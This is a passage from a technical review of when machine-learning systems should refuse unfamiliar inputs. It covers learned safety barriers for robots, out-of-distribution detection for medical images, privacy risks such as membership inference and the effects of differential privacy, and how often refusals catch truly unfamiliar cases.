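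These results suggest that a uniform penalty is a reasonable default if the detector is good. Wang and colleagues found that a stronger penalty worked better when the recorded behaviour was narrow, and a weaker one when it was diverse. They acknowledge that DOSER depends on how accurately its model predicts the next state. This is a serious limitation, because the model must predict the results of actions missing from its training data. A wrong prediction only lowers a simulated robot's score, but it could make a real robot fall.

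### Learning a barrier from recorded data

A control barrier function, B(x), marks out a region that a robot should never leave. It is at least zero inside the region, and in every state there the robot must have some control for which

dB/dt ≥ −κ · B(x).

Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) used κ = 0.1 in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, so B may fall by at most 0.1 per second when B = 1, and by at most 0.01 per second when B = 0.1. At the boundary, where B = 0, B cannot fall, so the robot can approach the boundary but not cross it.

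Yu and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the barrier function B from 40 minutes of manually driving a wheeled robot around pedestrians, including 25 minutes of failures. They left the states just before each collision unlabelled, because the robot might still have been able to escape. During training, the method labels such a state safe only if it finds a control leading to a state that B rates as safe and a rejection model accepts as familiar.

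The robot makes the same two checks while driving. It samples possible controls, discards any that lead to an unsafe or unfamiliar state, and chooses the remaining one that best moves it towards its goal. If none remain, the algorithm returns an error. This robot moves at no more than 0.22 metres per second, so it could probably just stop, but a faster machine would need another fallback.

In 30 real runs, this method succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 46.7% for a standard learned barrier and 86.7% for the best conventional navigation system. It beat the conventional system by only two runs, which could easily be chance. Yu and colleagues don't claim a complete guarantee of safety.

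All the failures involved pedestrians moving in ways that differed from the training data, which a rejection model should catch. The model may have missed these cases because Yu and colleagues trained it to separate safe states from unsafe ones, and it rejects states that it can't confidently classify as safe. That is closer to ambiguity rejection than to novelty rejection, so it might confidently accept a completely new situation.

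### What training and run-time refusal leave unprotected

CQL's penalty applies only in recorded states. If a gust of wind carries the lander into a state that no recorded flight reached, the policy still chooses an action, and the values it relies on are guesses again. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning (2025)* describes the same problem in agents that copy an expert. They reach states missing from the demonstrations and respond badly, and the errors compound. Training also can't protect the lander if its engine weakens after the recordings end, and a policy trained this way has no way to raise an alarm.

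A run-time detector can respond to the gust or the weak engine if it detects the problem in time and the fallback works. But it doesn't change the policy, so a policy that overestimates the value of unfamiliar actions will keep choosing them, and the detector will keep interrupting it. Conservative training should make these interruptions rarer, which is a good reason to use both. Neither method prevents mistakes in familiar states, such as a bad landing technique that the policy learned from the recordings.

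An expert can also help after a run by labelling the states the agent reached with the correct actions, which developers then use to retrain it. DAgger, an imitation learning method, works this way. Retraining makes those states familiar in later runs, but it doesn't protect the agent the first time it reaches them.

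## Which medical images should a classifier refuse?

Yang and colleagues call medical image classification a high-risk task that needs the conservative rule. They cite only *MOOD 2020* (Zimmerer, Full and colleagues, 2022) for this, a report on a public competition to detect abnormal scans.

Entrants in the competition trained their programs on 800 brain scans made by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and 550 abdominal scans made by computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections from X-rays. The organisers had found nothing abnormal in these scans beyond common variations. The programs then scored new scans from 0 to 1 for how likely they were to be abnormal. In a second task, they scored every pixel in the same way. The competition didn't involve a diagnostic classifier that could refuse scans.

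The organisers made most of the abnormal scans by altering normal ones. They added artificial tumours, shuffled pixels, left out slices or inserted a picture of a gorilla, and they kept the details secret so that nobody could train for them. They also prepared the training and test scans in the same way to avoid any other differences. The competition therefore provides little evidence about scans from new scanners, which are OOD under some definitions but not others.

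Zimmerer and colleagues found that every program's performance varied greatly between types of anomaly, which made the programs hard to recommend for clinical practice. *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* objects that the competition had no downstream task, such as outlining an organ, and that artificial local corruptions can bias the results. Without such a task, nobody can tell whether a model would get the flagged scans wrong. The citation shows that researchers want to detect unusual scans, not that a classifier should refuse all of them.

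### Five departures from the training data

In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) add a third type, *contextual shift*, to semantic and covariate shift. A contextual shift is a change in the imaging method or the body part. They class changes in the view, the image quality, how staff acquire or process the image, or the patient group as covariate shift.

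Hong and colleagues added contextual shift because the usual two types of distribution shift group very different images together. For example, a classifier trained on chest X-rays might receive a faint X-ray and a CT slice, both from patients with lung opacity, a hazy area it was trained to recognize. Both images would normally count as covariate shift because their label is known. But the classifier may still read the faint X-ray correctly, whereas Hong and colleagues consider any answer to the CT slice meaningless.

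This example is a problem for the label-distribution definition. Under a literal reading, the classifier should accept the CT slice because the patient's condition is one of the available labels.

The table applies the label-distribution definition to five common departures. The classifier refuses all five under the conservative rule. Under the model-specific definition, it always refuses the missing disease but refuses the others only when it would misclassify them.

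| Departure | Type of shift | Label-distribution definition | Harm from a wrong answer | Harm from a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of image | Contextual | Answer if the condition is known | A meaningless finding enters the patient's record | Staff have to find the right image |
| Poor acquisition, such as blur | Covariate | Answer | The classifier misses a lesion that the blur hides | The patient may need another scan |
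| New scanner or staining protocol | Covariate | Answer | The same mistake affects many patients | Specialists have to read every image |
| New patient population | Covariate | Answer | Errors fall mainly on one group | That group doesn't benefit from the classifier |
| Disease missing from training | Semantic | Refuse | The patient may receive the wrong treatment | A doctor spends time on the image |

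The easiest images to refuse are those of a kind the classifier wasn't designed for, because it couldn't give a useful answer about them anyway. Hong and colleagues say that the system should reject such images "without any hesitation", since they usually result from a mistake or an attack.

If an image is poor, staff can often retake it, so a refusal may lead to a better answer a few minutes later. Retaking an image is harder during an operation. *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery* tested detectors with a network that estimates the distance to the surface of the retina. The researchers corrupted up to 90% of the scans and had each detector discard the same number. With the best detector, which uses Mahalanobis distance, the network's average error stayed almost constant as the share of corrupted scans rose.

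Four other detectors did worse than keeping every scan, which can happen when a detector discards too many good scans. If 50 of 100 scans are corrupted and a detector discards 40 good scans and 10 corrupted ones, the share of corrupted scans among those left rises from 50% to 80%. The test was easier than a real operation in one respect, because nobody in the operating theatre would know how many scans to discard.

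The conservative rule is most controversial for images from new scanners, protocols and populations. Hong and colleagues want training data to vary in these respects so that the model generalises, and they suggest updating it with images detected as out-of-distribution. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* treats an unseen hospital or population as a test of generalisation and measures how accurate and fair the diagnoses remain there.

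"New population" also covers very different cases. Hong and colleagues' examples are a child's chest X-ray given to a classifier trained on adults, and an X-ray showing an implant when the training images had none. A child's anatomy differs from an adult's throughout the image, which is a good reason for caution. An implant may cover only a small area and have no effect on the finding, but it could hide a lesion. Refusing either kind of image may exclude a whole group of patients, a problem discussed in a later section.

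Detectors often fail to flag diseases that were missing from the training data. Hong and colleagues report that, in the benchmark by Cao and colleagues, the Mahalanobis method was effective on every type of OOD input except new diseases. In another comparison, the method did much worse on chest X-rays than on natural photographs, possibly because the network represents X-rays of different conditions more similarly.

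### An easy case: photographs of the eye

*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a filter for software that reads fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye. The filter should remove chest X-rays, pictures of the outside of the eye and other kinds of retinal scan, which the software may also receive. Employees of VUNO, a company that sells such software, conducted the study.

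One study compared two filters. One takes 39 measurements of an image, such as its brightness and the roundness of the visible area, and passes them to 100 decision trees. The other is ResNet-18, a fairly small neural network. Both learned from 9,108 fundus photographs and 36,801 other images, minus those held out for testing. The other images included brain scans, teeth, skin lesions and views of the bowel.

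Both filters had an AUROC of 1.000 at every image size. On an external test set of 15,234 images, the decision trees' accuracy ranged from 98.5% to 99.9% and the network's from 99.5% to 100%. But two image collections, one of skin lesions and one of the bowel, are listed for both training and external testing, so the external test may be easier than it seems.

False refusals also have little effect on the accuracy figures, because only 597 of the external images were fundus photographs. A filter that refused everything would be 96.1% accurate. At their worst setting, the decision trees made about 229 mistakes. If all of these were refused fundus photographs, the false-refusal rate would be 38%. At their best setting, they made about 15 mistakes, so the rate would be at most about 3%. Since the AUROC was 1.000, a threshold other than the study's fixed 0.5 could probably avoid most of these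 mistakes.

The study recommends the decision trees because they took 31 milliseconds per image, compared with 183 for the network on the same processor. But most of the network's time was spent loading the model and the image. Without loading, the trees took 16 milliseconds and the network took 10. The network might be just as fast as the trees in a clinic that keeps it in memory.

A simple filter works here because fundus photographs look alike in obvious ways. The decision trees relied most on whether the visible area was round, the corners were dark and the texture was smooth. These features would distinguish a fundus photograph from a chest X-ray, but a photograph of an eye disease missing from training would normally have them too, so a filter like this can't enforce the whole conservative rule. According to the study, its data may also not cover hand-held or smartphone cameras.

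### Where the same detectors fail

In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) found a large gap between obvious and subtle departures from familiar data. They tested a skin-lesion classifier that was 92.1% accurate on familiar data and a lung-sound classifier that was 78.5% accurate. The skin classifier labelled every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion, an abnormality of the blood vessels.

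The table shows how often two detectors refused unfamiliar inputs when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The Gram detector checks whether correlations between a network's features fall outside the ranges found in training.

| Unfamiliar input | Classifier's accuracy | Refused by Mahalanobis | Refused by Gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | No correct answer | 100% | 95% |
| Everyday photographs | No correct answer | 99.8% | 95% |
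| Skin lesions from another collection | 74.0% | 10% | 26% |
| Lung sounds from another stethoscope collection | 2.1% | 46% | 42% |

A perfectly conservative detector would have refused every image in the second collection of skin lesions, avoiding 260 errors per 1,000 images but discarding 740 correct answers. By Chow's rule, refusing them all is worthwhile if an error is more than 3.8 times as bad as a refusal, which is probably true of a missed melanoma. But with the Mahalanobis detector, the system would still have answered about 900 of the 1,000 images.

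The lung sounds are a clearer case for refusal because the classifier got only 2.1% of them right, yet both detectors accepted more than half. Random guessing among four answers should get 25% right, so there may also have been a mismatch in the labels or in how the researchers prepared the recordings. A hospital would want to know about the failure, whatever its cause, before using the classifier.

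### Judging detection separately from generalisation

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) presents three benchmarks built from 14 medical datasets. Each benchmark has a classifier for one task and four groups of images: ordinary, covariate-shifted, near out-of-distribution (OOD) and far OOD.

| Classifier's task | Ordinary images | Covariate-shifted | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
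| Recognise dividing cells on tissue slides | Slides from one scanner | Similar slides from two other scanners | Other cancers in people and dogs | Cervical and breast cells with other stains |
| Identify instruments in gallbladder surgery | Video frames without smoke | Frames with medium or heavy smoke | Other operations and instruments, including robotic ones | Bowel polyps and eye surgery |
| Distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition | T1-weighted brain MRI | T2-weighted MRI, and T1-weighted MRI from another scanner | Strokes, tumours and CT scans | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

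T1 and T2 weighting are MRI settings that bring out different contrasts between tissues. The smoke comes from surgeons sealing tissue with heat. Gutbrod and colleagues took the ordinary and smoky frames from six operations at a single hospital to avoid other differences between them.

The CT scans in the last row show people from the same study as the ordinary MRI scans, so the possible diagnoses are the same. Gutbrod and colleagues class them as near OOD because brain shrinkage is less visible on CT, so the classifier is likely to fail. They make this exception whenever the context changes enough that they expect unreliable answers. Their categories therefore depend partly on how the images differ and partly on expected errors, as in the model-specific definition.

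Full-spectrum detection penalises a detector for flagging images from a new scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues accept that this is useful for measuring generalisation, but they want to measure detection separately. Medical training data are often scarce or private, so developers may be unable to make a classifier work on every scanner. Detecting images from a new scanner may then do more good than trying to generalise to them.

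This is a good reason to report the two results separately. From a single combined score, a hospital can't tell whether a detector accepted a new scanner's images because the classifier could classify them accurately or because the detector missed the change. The hospital needs to know the classifier's accuracy on those images before deciding whether to refuse them.

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors that engineers can add to an existing classifier without retraining it. The table gives the AUROC for six of them. The first three result columns show how well each detector separated covariate-shifted images from ordinary ones, as the conservative rule requires. The last column gives the average AUROC for near-OOD images across the three tasks.

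| Detector | New slide scanners | Surgical smoke | New MRI setting or scanner | Near OOD, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 0.99 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| ViM | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Maximum probability | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Energy | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Four of these detectors detected the MRI changes almost perfectly, but only MDSEns detected the new slide scanners reliably. An AUROC below 0.5 means a detector usually ranked the shifted images as more familiar than the ordinary ones. If a hospital used maximum probability to enforce the conservative rule, it would tend to refuse clear surgical frames before smoky ones.

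Smoke may be difficult to detect because it often appears away from the instruments. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that a network trained to recognise instruments makes little use of those areas. Smoke there might not affect the network's answer either, so refusing those frames could be a waste. A classifier for organs would probably be more sensitive to smoke, because smoke can hide an organ.

### What the best detector recognises

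MDSEns is a version of the Mahalanobis method that combines distances from many layers of the network, while the plain version in the table uses only the features just before the final layer. Early layers respond to simple properties such as edges and colours, which often change with the equipment. This sensitivity explains much of MDSEns's success, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the results may be misleading.

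The detector MDSEns almost perfectly separated ordinary tissue slides from a group that differed in cell type, species, scanner and institution. It did much worse on a second group, which came from the same scanner and institution as the ordinary slides and differed mainly in cell type. MDSEns therefore responded more to covariate shift than to semantic shift, like the detectors in the ImageNet-OOD test.

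MDSEns was also designed to set each layer's weight using both ordinary and OOD images. Gutbrod and colleagues then tuned the detectors on separate images from the same near-OOD datasets they used for testing. Such tuning can make a detector look better than it would be at catching unforeseen changes.

The classifier's confidence was a particularly poor guide in surgery. Its confidence averaged 79% when it identified an ordinary instrument as a grasper, a tool for holding tissue, but 94% when it gave the same answer for robotic instruments from a different dataset. The features of many unfamiliar instruments were close to those of the grasper, so the classifier seems to have defaulted to "grasper".

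Detectors that do well on natural photographs ranked lower on medical images. Maximum probability, which matched newer detectors in the ImageNet-OOD test, ranked 17th of 24 for near OOD, and energy ranked 22nd. Feature-based methods tended to do better on medical images, while those based on probabilities or logits did better on ImageNet. ViM, which combines features and logits, came closest to working well on both, with an average near-OOD AUROC of 0.81 on the medical benchmarks and 0.72 on ImageNet.

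Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the features of medical images form more compact groups because the images vary less and belong to fewer classes. Pixel brightness had a standard deviation of about 0.15 in two of their datasets, compared with 0.23 in ImageNet. The explanation is plausible, but they leave testing it to future research. Until then, a hospital should choose a detector by comparing how candidates perform on its own kind of images.

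Even a high-ranking method may accept many images it should refuse. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, ViM accepted an average of 49% of near-OOD images. MDSEns accepted 12%, but only with the advantages described above. The fundus filter's perfect AUROC is therefore no reason to expect similar results for an unknown disease.

### Intended use and familiar data

Regulation provides another way to decide which images a classifier should receive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a medical device for its manufacturer's stated intended use, including the condition and patients the device is for. This stated use is similar to the written design domain that engineers use for vehicles and aircraft. It may include cases outside the training distribution and exclude cases within it.

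If a manufacturer intends a classifier only for adults, a child's X-ray falls outside its intended use even if the classifier would read it correctly. An adult's X-ray from a new scanner may fall within the intended use even if the training data contain nothing like it. An intended-use statement doesn't make the software refuse any images, and US law generally leaves doctors free to use a marketed device for other purposes.

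A hospital can enforce some of these limits without a familiarity score. Image files usually record the imaging method, the part of the body, the equipment and the patient's age, so software can check these before the classifier runs. These checks would reject a correctly labelled CT slice or child's X-ray more reliably than a detector that has to infer the difference from pixels. They wouldn't catch a mislabelled image, a blurred image or an unknown disease.

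### Showing a familiarity score to the user

Software can show its result for an unfamiliar input with a warning instead of withholding it. Park and colleagues were mainly interested in health apps that people use without a doctor, so they tested this with 192 people recruited online. Each participant considered 24 imaginary cases involving skin photographs, lung sounds or movement readings for Parkinson's disease. Half of the cases came with a "confidence score" from 0 to 100.

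Despite its name, the score measures how familiar an input is. Park and colleagues scaled it so that 95% of familiar inputs would score at least 90 and less familiar ones would score lower. They told participants that every classifier was 90% accurate, then asked them how much they trusted each result and whether they would base a medical decision on it.

As expected, people trusted results more when they came with a high score than when they came without a score, and less when they came with a low score. The table gives the effect sizes. Researchers commonly regard 0.1 as small, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large.

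| Cases | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to make a medical decision |
|---|---|---|
| High familiarity score | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Low familiarity score | 0.317 | 0.158 |

The score had less effect on willingness to act than on trust, so showing a low score is a weaker protection than refusing to give a result. High scores also had more effect than low ones, which is a concern because the classifier can still be wrong about a familiar input. With the Mahalanobis detector, about 90% of the second collection of skin lesions would score 90 or more, but the classifier diagnosed only 74% of that collection correctly. Someone who read a score of 90 as a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis would be too confident.

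Participants also learned, to some extent, which inputs suit the classifiers. After seeing the cases for each type of data, they had to pick which of five examples would score highly. The overlap between their choices and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for movement readings. Users of an app might therefore learn to take better photographs, which they would not learn from an unexplained refusal.

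Park and colleagues acknowledge that the cases were hypothetical and that participants knew the data weren't their own. Participants could also judge for themselves whether a picture looked suitable, so the score may not have caused all of the change in trust. They suggest assigning scores at random to separate the score's effect from that of people's own judgment. The study measured trust and willingness to act, so it is unclear whether the score would improve medical decisions. It is also unclear whether doctors would respond to it the same way.

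## What does refusal do in privacy-sensitive settings?

A hospital that uses an X-ray classifier has to protect the patients whose records trained it as well as those whose images it reads. Yang and colleagues recommend the conservative rule for privacy-sensitive settings, but they give no example of one and cite only *A Review of Deep Learning Security and Privacy Defensive Techniques* (Ashraf, Mian and colleagues, 2020). According to its abstract, this is a general survey of threats to deep learning and ways to counter them. The abstract warns that models often hold sensitive information about users and that attacks can cause wrong predictions, but it doesn't mention refusing unfamiliar inputs. The citation supports the uncontroversial claim that privacy matters in deep learning, but it doesn't explain how refusal would help.

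On the reading closest to the cited work, a model should refuse strange queries because they may come from an attacker. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) makes a similar argument based on the fail-safe default, a computer security principle under which a system denies access unless it has a reason to allow it. A classifier could follow this principle by withholding low-confidence answers.

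Papernot acknowledges that attackers can adapt to the threshold, so refusal only makes an attack harder. Refusal would also do little to stop someone who wants to learn about a particular patient in the training data. That patient's record looks ordinary, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would accept it.

### Recognising only enrolled people

Biometric systems, which recognise people by their faces or other physical traits, often guard private information. Suppose an office door has to recognise 20 enrolled employees. A stranger is a new class, so the door should stay shut under all three definitions of what to refuse. Researchers call this task open set recognition, and it can be done without the conservative rule.

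The definitions differ on how to treat an employee who has grown a beard, which is covariate shift, and an intruder who holds up a photograph of an employee. The face in the photograph belongs to a known class, so a system that applied the label-distribution definition literally would open the door. Under the model-specific definition, the decision depends on whether the correct answer is the face in the picture or the person holding it. Yang and colleagues treat detecting forged biometrics, like detecting forged paintings, as sensory anomaly detection. Forgery is a good reason to refuse inputs because of how they look, although Yang and colleagues don't connect it to their claim about privacy.

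The relative harm of the two errors also favours refusal. If admitting an intruder is 1,000 times as bad as making an employee use a key card, then under Chow's rule the door should stay shut whenever the chance of an error is above 0.1%. With a threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary inputs, 20 employees who each enter four times a day would get about four false refusals a day. The employee with the beard might be refused every time until somebody enrols the new face. This case for the rule rests on reasoning, because Yang and colleagues cite no biometric study for their privacy claim.

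### Models that fail outside their licensed domain

The owner of a model may want to prevent people from using it on unapproved data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, train a network to do well in one domain and badly in others, mainly to protect the model as intellectual property. They also imagine a company that trains a recommendation system on adults' data and wants to keep teenagers from using it.

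Let L_S be the network's loss in the source domain, where it should work, and L_A its loss in an auxiliary domain, where it should fail. The simplest objective is to minimise

L\* = L_S − min(β, α · L_A),

with α = 0.1 and β = 1. Training then lowers the loss in the source domain and raises it in the auxiliary one. If L_S = 0.2 and L_A = 5, for example, L\* = 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Once L_A reaches 10, the second term reaches its limit of 1, so it can't dominate the training.

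This objective has a loophole. The network might extract the same features in both domains and fail only because of its final layers. Someone with a few labelled examples could then retrain those layers and restore its accuracy. Wang and colleagues therefore also reward the network for separating the two domains' features:

L = L_S − min(β, α · L_A · L_dis), where L_dis = min(β′, α′ · MMD).

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the average similarity of features within the source domain, plus the average within the auxiliary domain, minus twice the average between the two. When the two domains' features look alike, MMD is close to zero, and so is the product α · L_A · L_dis. Wrong answers therefore do little to improve the training objective unless the network also separates the features.

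If the owner knows which domain to block, images from that domain serve as the auxiliary domain. Otherwise, a generative network creates the auxiliary domain by varying the source images. Wang and colleagues tested the method on five sets of digits and several collections of photographs and other images, and report that performance fell significantly on unauthorised data. An owner can also use the deliberate failures to prove that a copied model is theirs, and six methods for removing such ownership marks didn't work.

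A model that fails outside its domain still gives an answer, so it isn't refusing. If a vendor used this method to license the X-ray classifier for one scanner, the classifier would give a wrong finding for an image from a new scanner, and nothing would alert the doctor. The conservative rule is meant to prevent this. Still, the method might make refusal easier, because it puts information about the domain into the network's features. A vendor could use those features to detect the new scanner and withhold the finding.

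None of this protects the people in the training data. Wang and colleagues drop the common feature-learning goal of keeping as little information about the input as possible. That might increase the risk to those people.

### Training data that nobody can pool

Confidentiality can prevent hospitals from combining their records. *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (Wei and Liu, 2024) describes federated learning, which lets them train a shared model without doing so. A central server sends a model to the hospitals, each hospital trains it on its own records, and the server combines the updates they send back. This process repeats for many rounds, and the records never leave the hospitals.

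Suppose five hospitals train an X-ray classifier this way and a sixth wants to use it. Wei and Liu note that data in such systems differ between participants. Staff at the sixth hospital can't look through the training images to check whether any came from scanners or patients like theirs, so assuming a high error rate is a reasonable precaution. This is probably the most convincing reading of the survey's claim.

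Confidentiality also makes the conservative rule harder to apply, because a detector has to learn what is familiar from confidential images. A Mahalanobis detector needs only the mean and covariance of the images' features, which hospitals can combine without sharing the features of each image. If one hospital has 300 images of a condition with an average of 2 on some feature, and another has 100 with an average of 6, the combined average is (300 × 2 + 100 × 6)/400 = 3. Covariances can be combined in a similar way. A nearest-neighbour detector needs the features of every training image, which hospitals may be unwilling to share. If each hospital fits a detector to its own images instead, the detector may refuse images that would be familiar at the other hospitals.

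Instead of relying on refusal, the sixth hospital can test the model on its own labelled X-rays, because the model can be shared even though the training data can't. By the earlier calculation, 149 correct readings in a row would be good evidence of an error rate below 2%. Testing is harder when developers can't see the new inputs either, as with a model that reads private messages on people's phones.

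Even in privacy-sensitive settings, refusal protects accuracy more than privacy. Wei and Liu list misclassification caused by OOD inputs as a separate threat from the disclosure of who was in the training data.

### Can a familiarity score reveal who was in the training data?

*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) describes *membership inference* as trying to detect whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a classifier was trained only on X-rays of patients at an HIV clinic, knowing that someone's X-ray was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis. Adding an out-of-distribution detector could make that disclosure more likely.

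The risk is clearest with a nearest-neighbour detector that scores an image's familiarity by its distance to the single closest training image. An X-ray from the training data is at distance zero from itself, so it gets the highest possible score. Papernot recommends a related method for explaining predictions and rejecting manipulated inputs. The method searches the training data for the examples whose internal representations are closest to the new input's, which also ties its output to individual training records.

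A familiarity score doesn't have to reveal whether an image was in the training data. X-rays that the hospital kept out of training come from the same distribution as those it used, so an ideal detector would score both groups equally. The detector leaks membership when it has overfitted and scores training images higher. The strictest version of the conservative rule, which accepts only the training examples, would be the worst for privacy because every acceptance would confirm membership.

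Equal average scores do not rule out a leak. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains that researchers measure the share of members an attack identifies while wrongly naming very few non-members. Suppose an attack correctly names 1% of 10,000 people in the training data and wrongly names 0.1% of 10,000 others. Of the 110 people it names, 100 (91%) are members, although it misses the other 9,900 members. The paper links this measure to the EU's data protection law, under which the test is whether singling someone out is "reasonably likely". *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) found that the risk varies from record to record.

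Outliers are often among the records that leak, so one might expect the patients with the most unusual X-rays to be the most exposed. *Why Train More?* (2023) found only a moderate connection. It gives each record a privacy score,

|μ_in − μ_out| / (σ_in + σ_out),

which compares the model's behaviour when the record is in the training data with its behaviour when the record is left out. The μ terms describe the typical behaviour in each case and the σ terms its spread. The correlation between this score and a detector's maximum-probability score was at most 0.551, and the energy score gave similar results. Even a correlation of 0.551 accounts for only about 30% of the variation, so an unusual record isn't necessarily an exposed one.

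This result concerns which records are at risk. There is little direct evidence on whether publishing a familiarity score adds to that risk. Anyone who has the score and the threshold can work out whether the system refused, so the decision alone can't reveal more than the score and threshold together. The 0-to-100 familiarity score that Park and colleagues showed to users could therefore reveal more than a plain refusal. A cautious hospital could hide the score and show only whether the system refused.

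### Refusing well under differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee that changing one record in the training data can have only a limited effect on the probability of any training outcome. Formally, a training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes S. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Leaving aside the small allowance δ, the probability of an outcome can differ by a factor of at most 2.7 when ε = 1, 20 when ε = 3 and about 1,100 when ε = 7. The standard method limits how much each example can influence a training step and then adds random noise.

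*Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2023) examines how private training affects a model's ability to refuse inputs it would get wrong. Some refusal methods cause no extra privacy loss. Maximum probability is one, because it uses only the finished model. Another, called SCTD, saves copies of the network during a single training run and refuses an input if too many earlier copies give a different answer from the final network.

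An ensemble uses more of the privacy budget than a single network, because each network trains on the same records. To keep the total at ε, each of M networks has to train with about ε/√M. With five networks and ε = 1, that is about 0.45 each, so every network needs more noise. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors would also use some of the budget, because they use the training images again to compute averages or features.

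Private training can also make mistakes harder to catch. Rabanser and colleagues generated 1,000 points from one class and a single point from another, about ten standard deviations away. A classifier trained without privacy got the outlier right. Private classifiers with ε set to 7, 3 and 1 all got it wrong, and their confidence in the wrong answer grew as privacy became stronger. Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record, and here one record held all the information about its class. Similarly, a private classifier could misdiagnose a patient with a very rare disease and be too confident for the error to trigger a refusal.

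Rabanser and colleagues then tested private models on four collections of small images. The table shows the highest coverage at which a private model could match the accuracy of an ordinary model that answers everything. The first three result columns give results for the best refusal method, which was usually SCTD.

| Images | Best method, ε = 7 | Best method, ε = 3 | Best method, ε = 1 | Maximum probability, ε = 1 |
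|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 86% | 84% | 73% | 65% |
| House numbers | 78% | 72% | 59% | 49% |
| Traffic signs | 93% | 83% | 30% | 13% |
| Everyday objects and animals | Below 30% | 20% | 4% | 0% |

At the strongest privacy level, the model had to refuse 27% of the clothing images and 96% of the everyday images. For traffic signs, the SCTD method gave more than twice the coverage of the maximum probability method.

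Some of this loss occurs because private models are less accurate. To separate the two effects, Rabanser and colleagues compared each model with a perfect refuser of the same accuracy. If a model is right on 80% of inputs, a perfect refuser makes no errors up to 80% coverage, and at 90% coverage its accuracy is 80/90, or 89%. The score is the area between the perfect refuser's curve of accuracy against coverage and the model's own. When maximum probability was used as the confidence measure, the score grew from 0.019 without privacy to 0.205 at ε = 1 on everyday images, and from 0.019 to 0.041 on clothing images.

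Rabanser and colleagues conclude that privacy damages refusal beyond the loss of accuracy. However, their score doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. Refusing at random gives a gap of −a · ln(a) for a model with accuracy a, which is about 0.09 at 90% accuracy and 0.35 at 50%, so a less accurate model can score worse. The outlier experiment is better evidence because the private classifiers all made the same mistake and differed in their confidence. The thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) includes this work and repeats its conclusions, so it isn't independent confirmation.

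The image tests used ordinary test images, so we can only infer how private training affects the detection of a new scanner or an unknown disease. The outlier experiment suggests that the conservative rule could help here. A detector that measured distance from the bulk of the training data would probably refuse a point ten standard deviations away, however confident the classifier was. But it would have to learn those distances under the same privacy limit, and it would also refuse patients with the rare disease even though the training data included a record from one of them.

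## How much usefulness does refusal cost?

Each refusal sends an image to the fallback, usually a radiologist, whether or not the classifier would have misclassified it. How much of this work is wasted depends on the detector and on how common unfamiliar images are.

### When unfamiliar images are rare

Suppose a hospital's classifier receives 10,000 images, of which 200 are OOD. Its OOD detector accepts 95% of familiar images and misses 30% of OOD ones. It therefore refuses 490 familiar images and 140 OOD images, and lets the other 60 OOD images through. Only 140 of the 630 refusals, or 22%, involve an OOD image.

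More generally, let π be the share of inputs that are OOD. If the detector refuses a share t of those and a share f of familiar inputs, the proportion of refusals that involve an OOD input is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The table keeps the same detector (t = 0.7, f = 0.05) and changes π.

| OOD share of 10,000 images | Familiar images refused | OOD images refused | OOD images accepted | Refusals that involve an OOD image |
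|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 7 | 3 | 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 498 | 35 | 15 | 6.6% |
| 2% | 490 | 140 | 60 | 22% |
| 10% | 450 | 700 | 300 | 61% |
| 50% | 250 | 3,500 | 1,500 | 93% |

The bottom row shows the result for a test set with as many OOD images as familiar ones, but most hospitals are probably nearer the top. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured this effect. On two datasets where the target event was common, an average of 95.5% of one detector's alarms were correct, compared with only 18.3% on a third dataset where the event made up 10.5% of cases. The formula predicted 17.7% for the third dataset.

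*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a test in which 87% of AI agent runs failed and at least 97% of a detector's failure alarms were correct. The paper estimates that 25% of alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of one detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble with a false-alarm rate 9.4 times as high.

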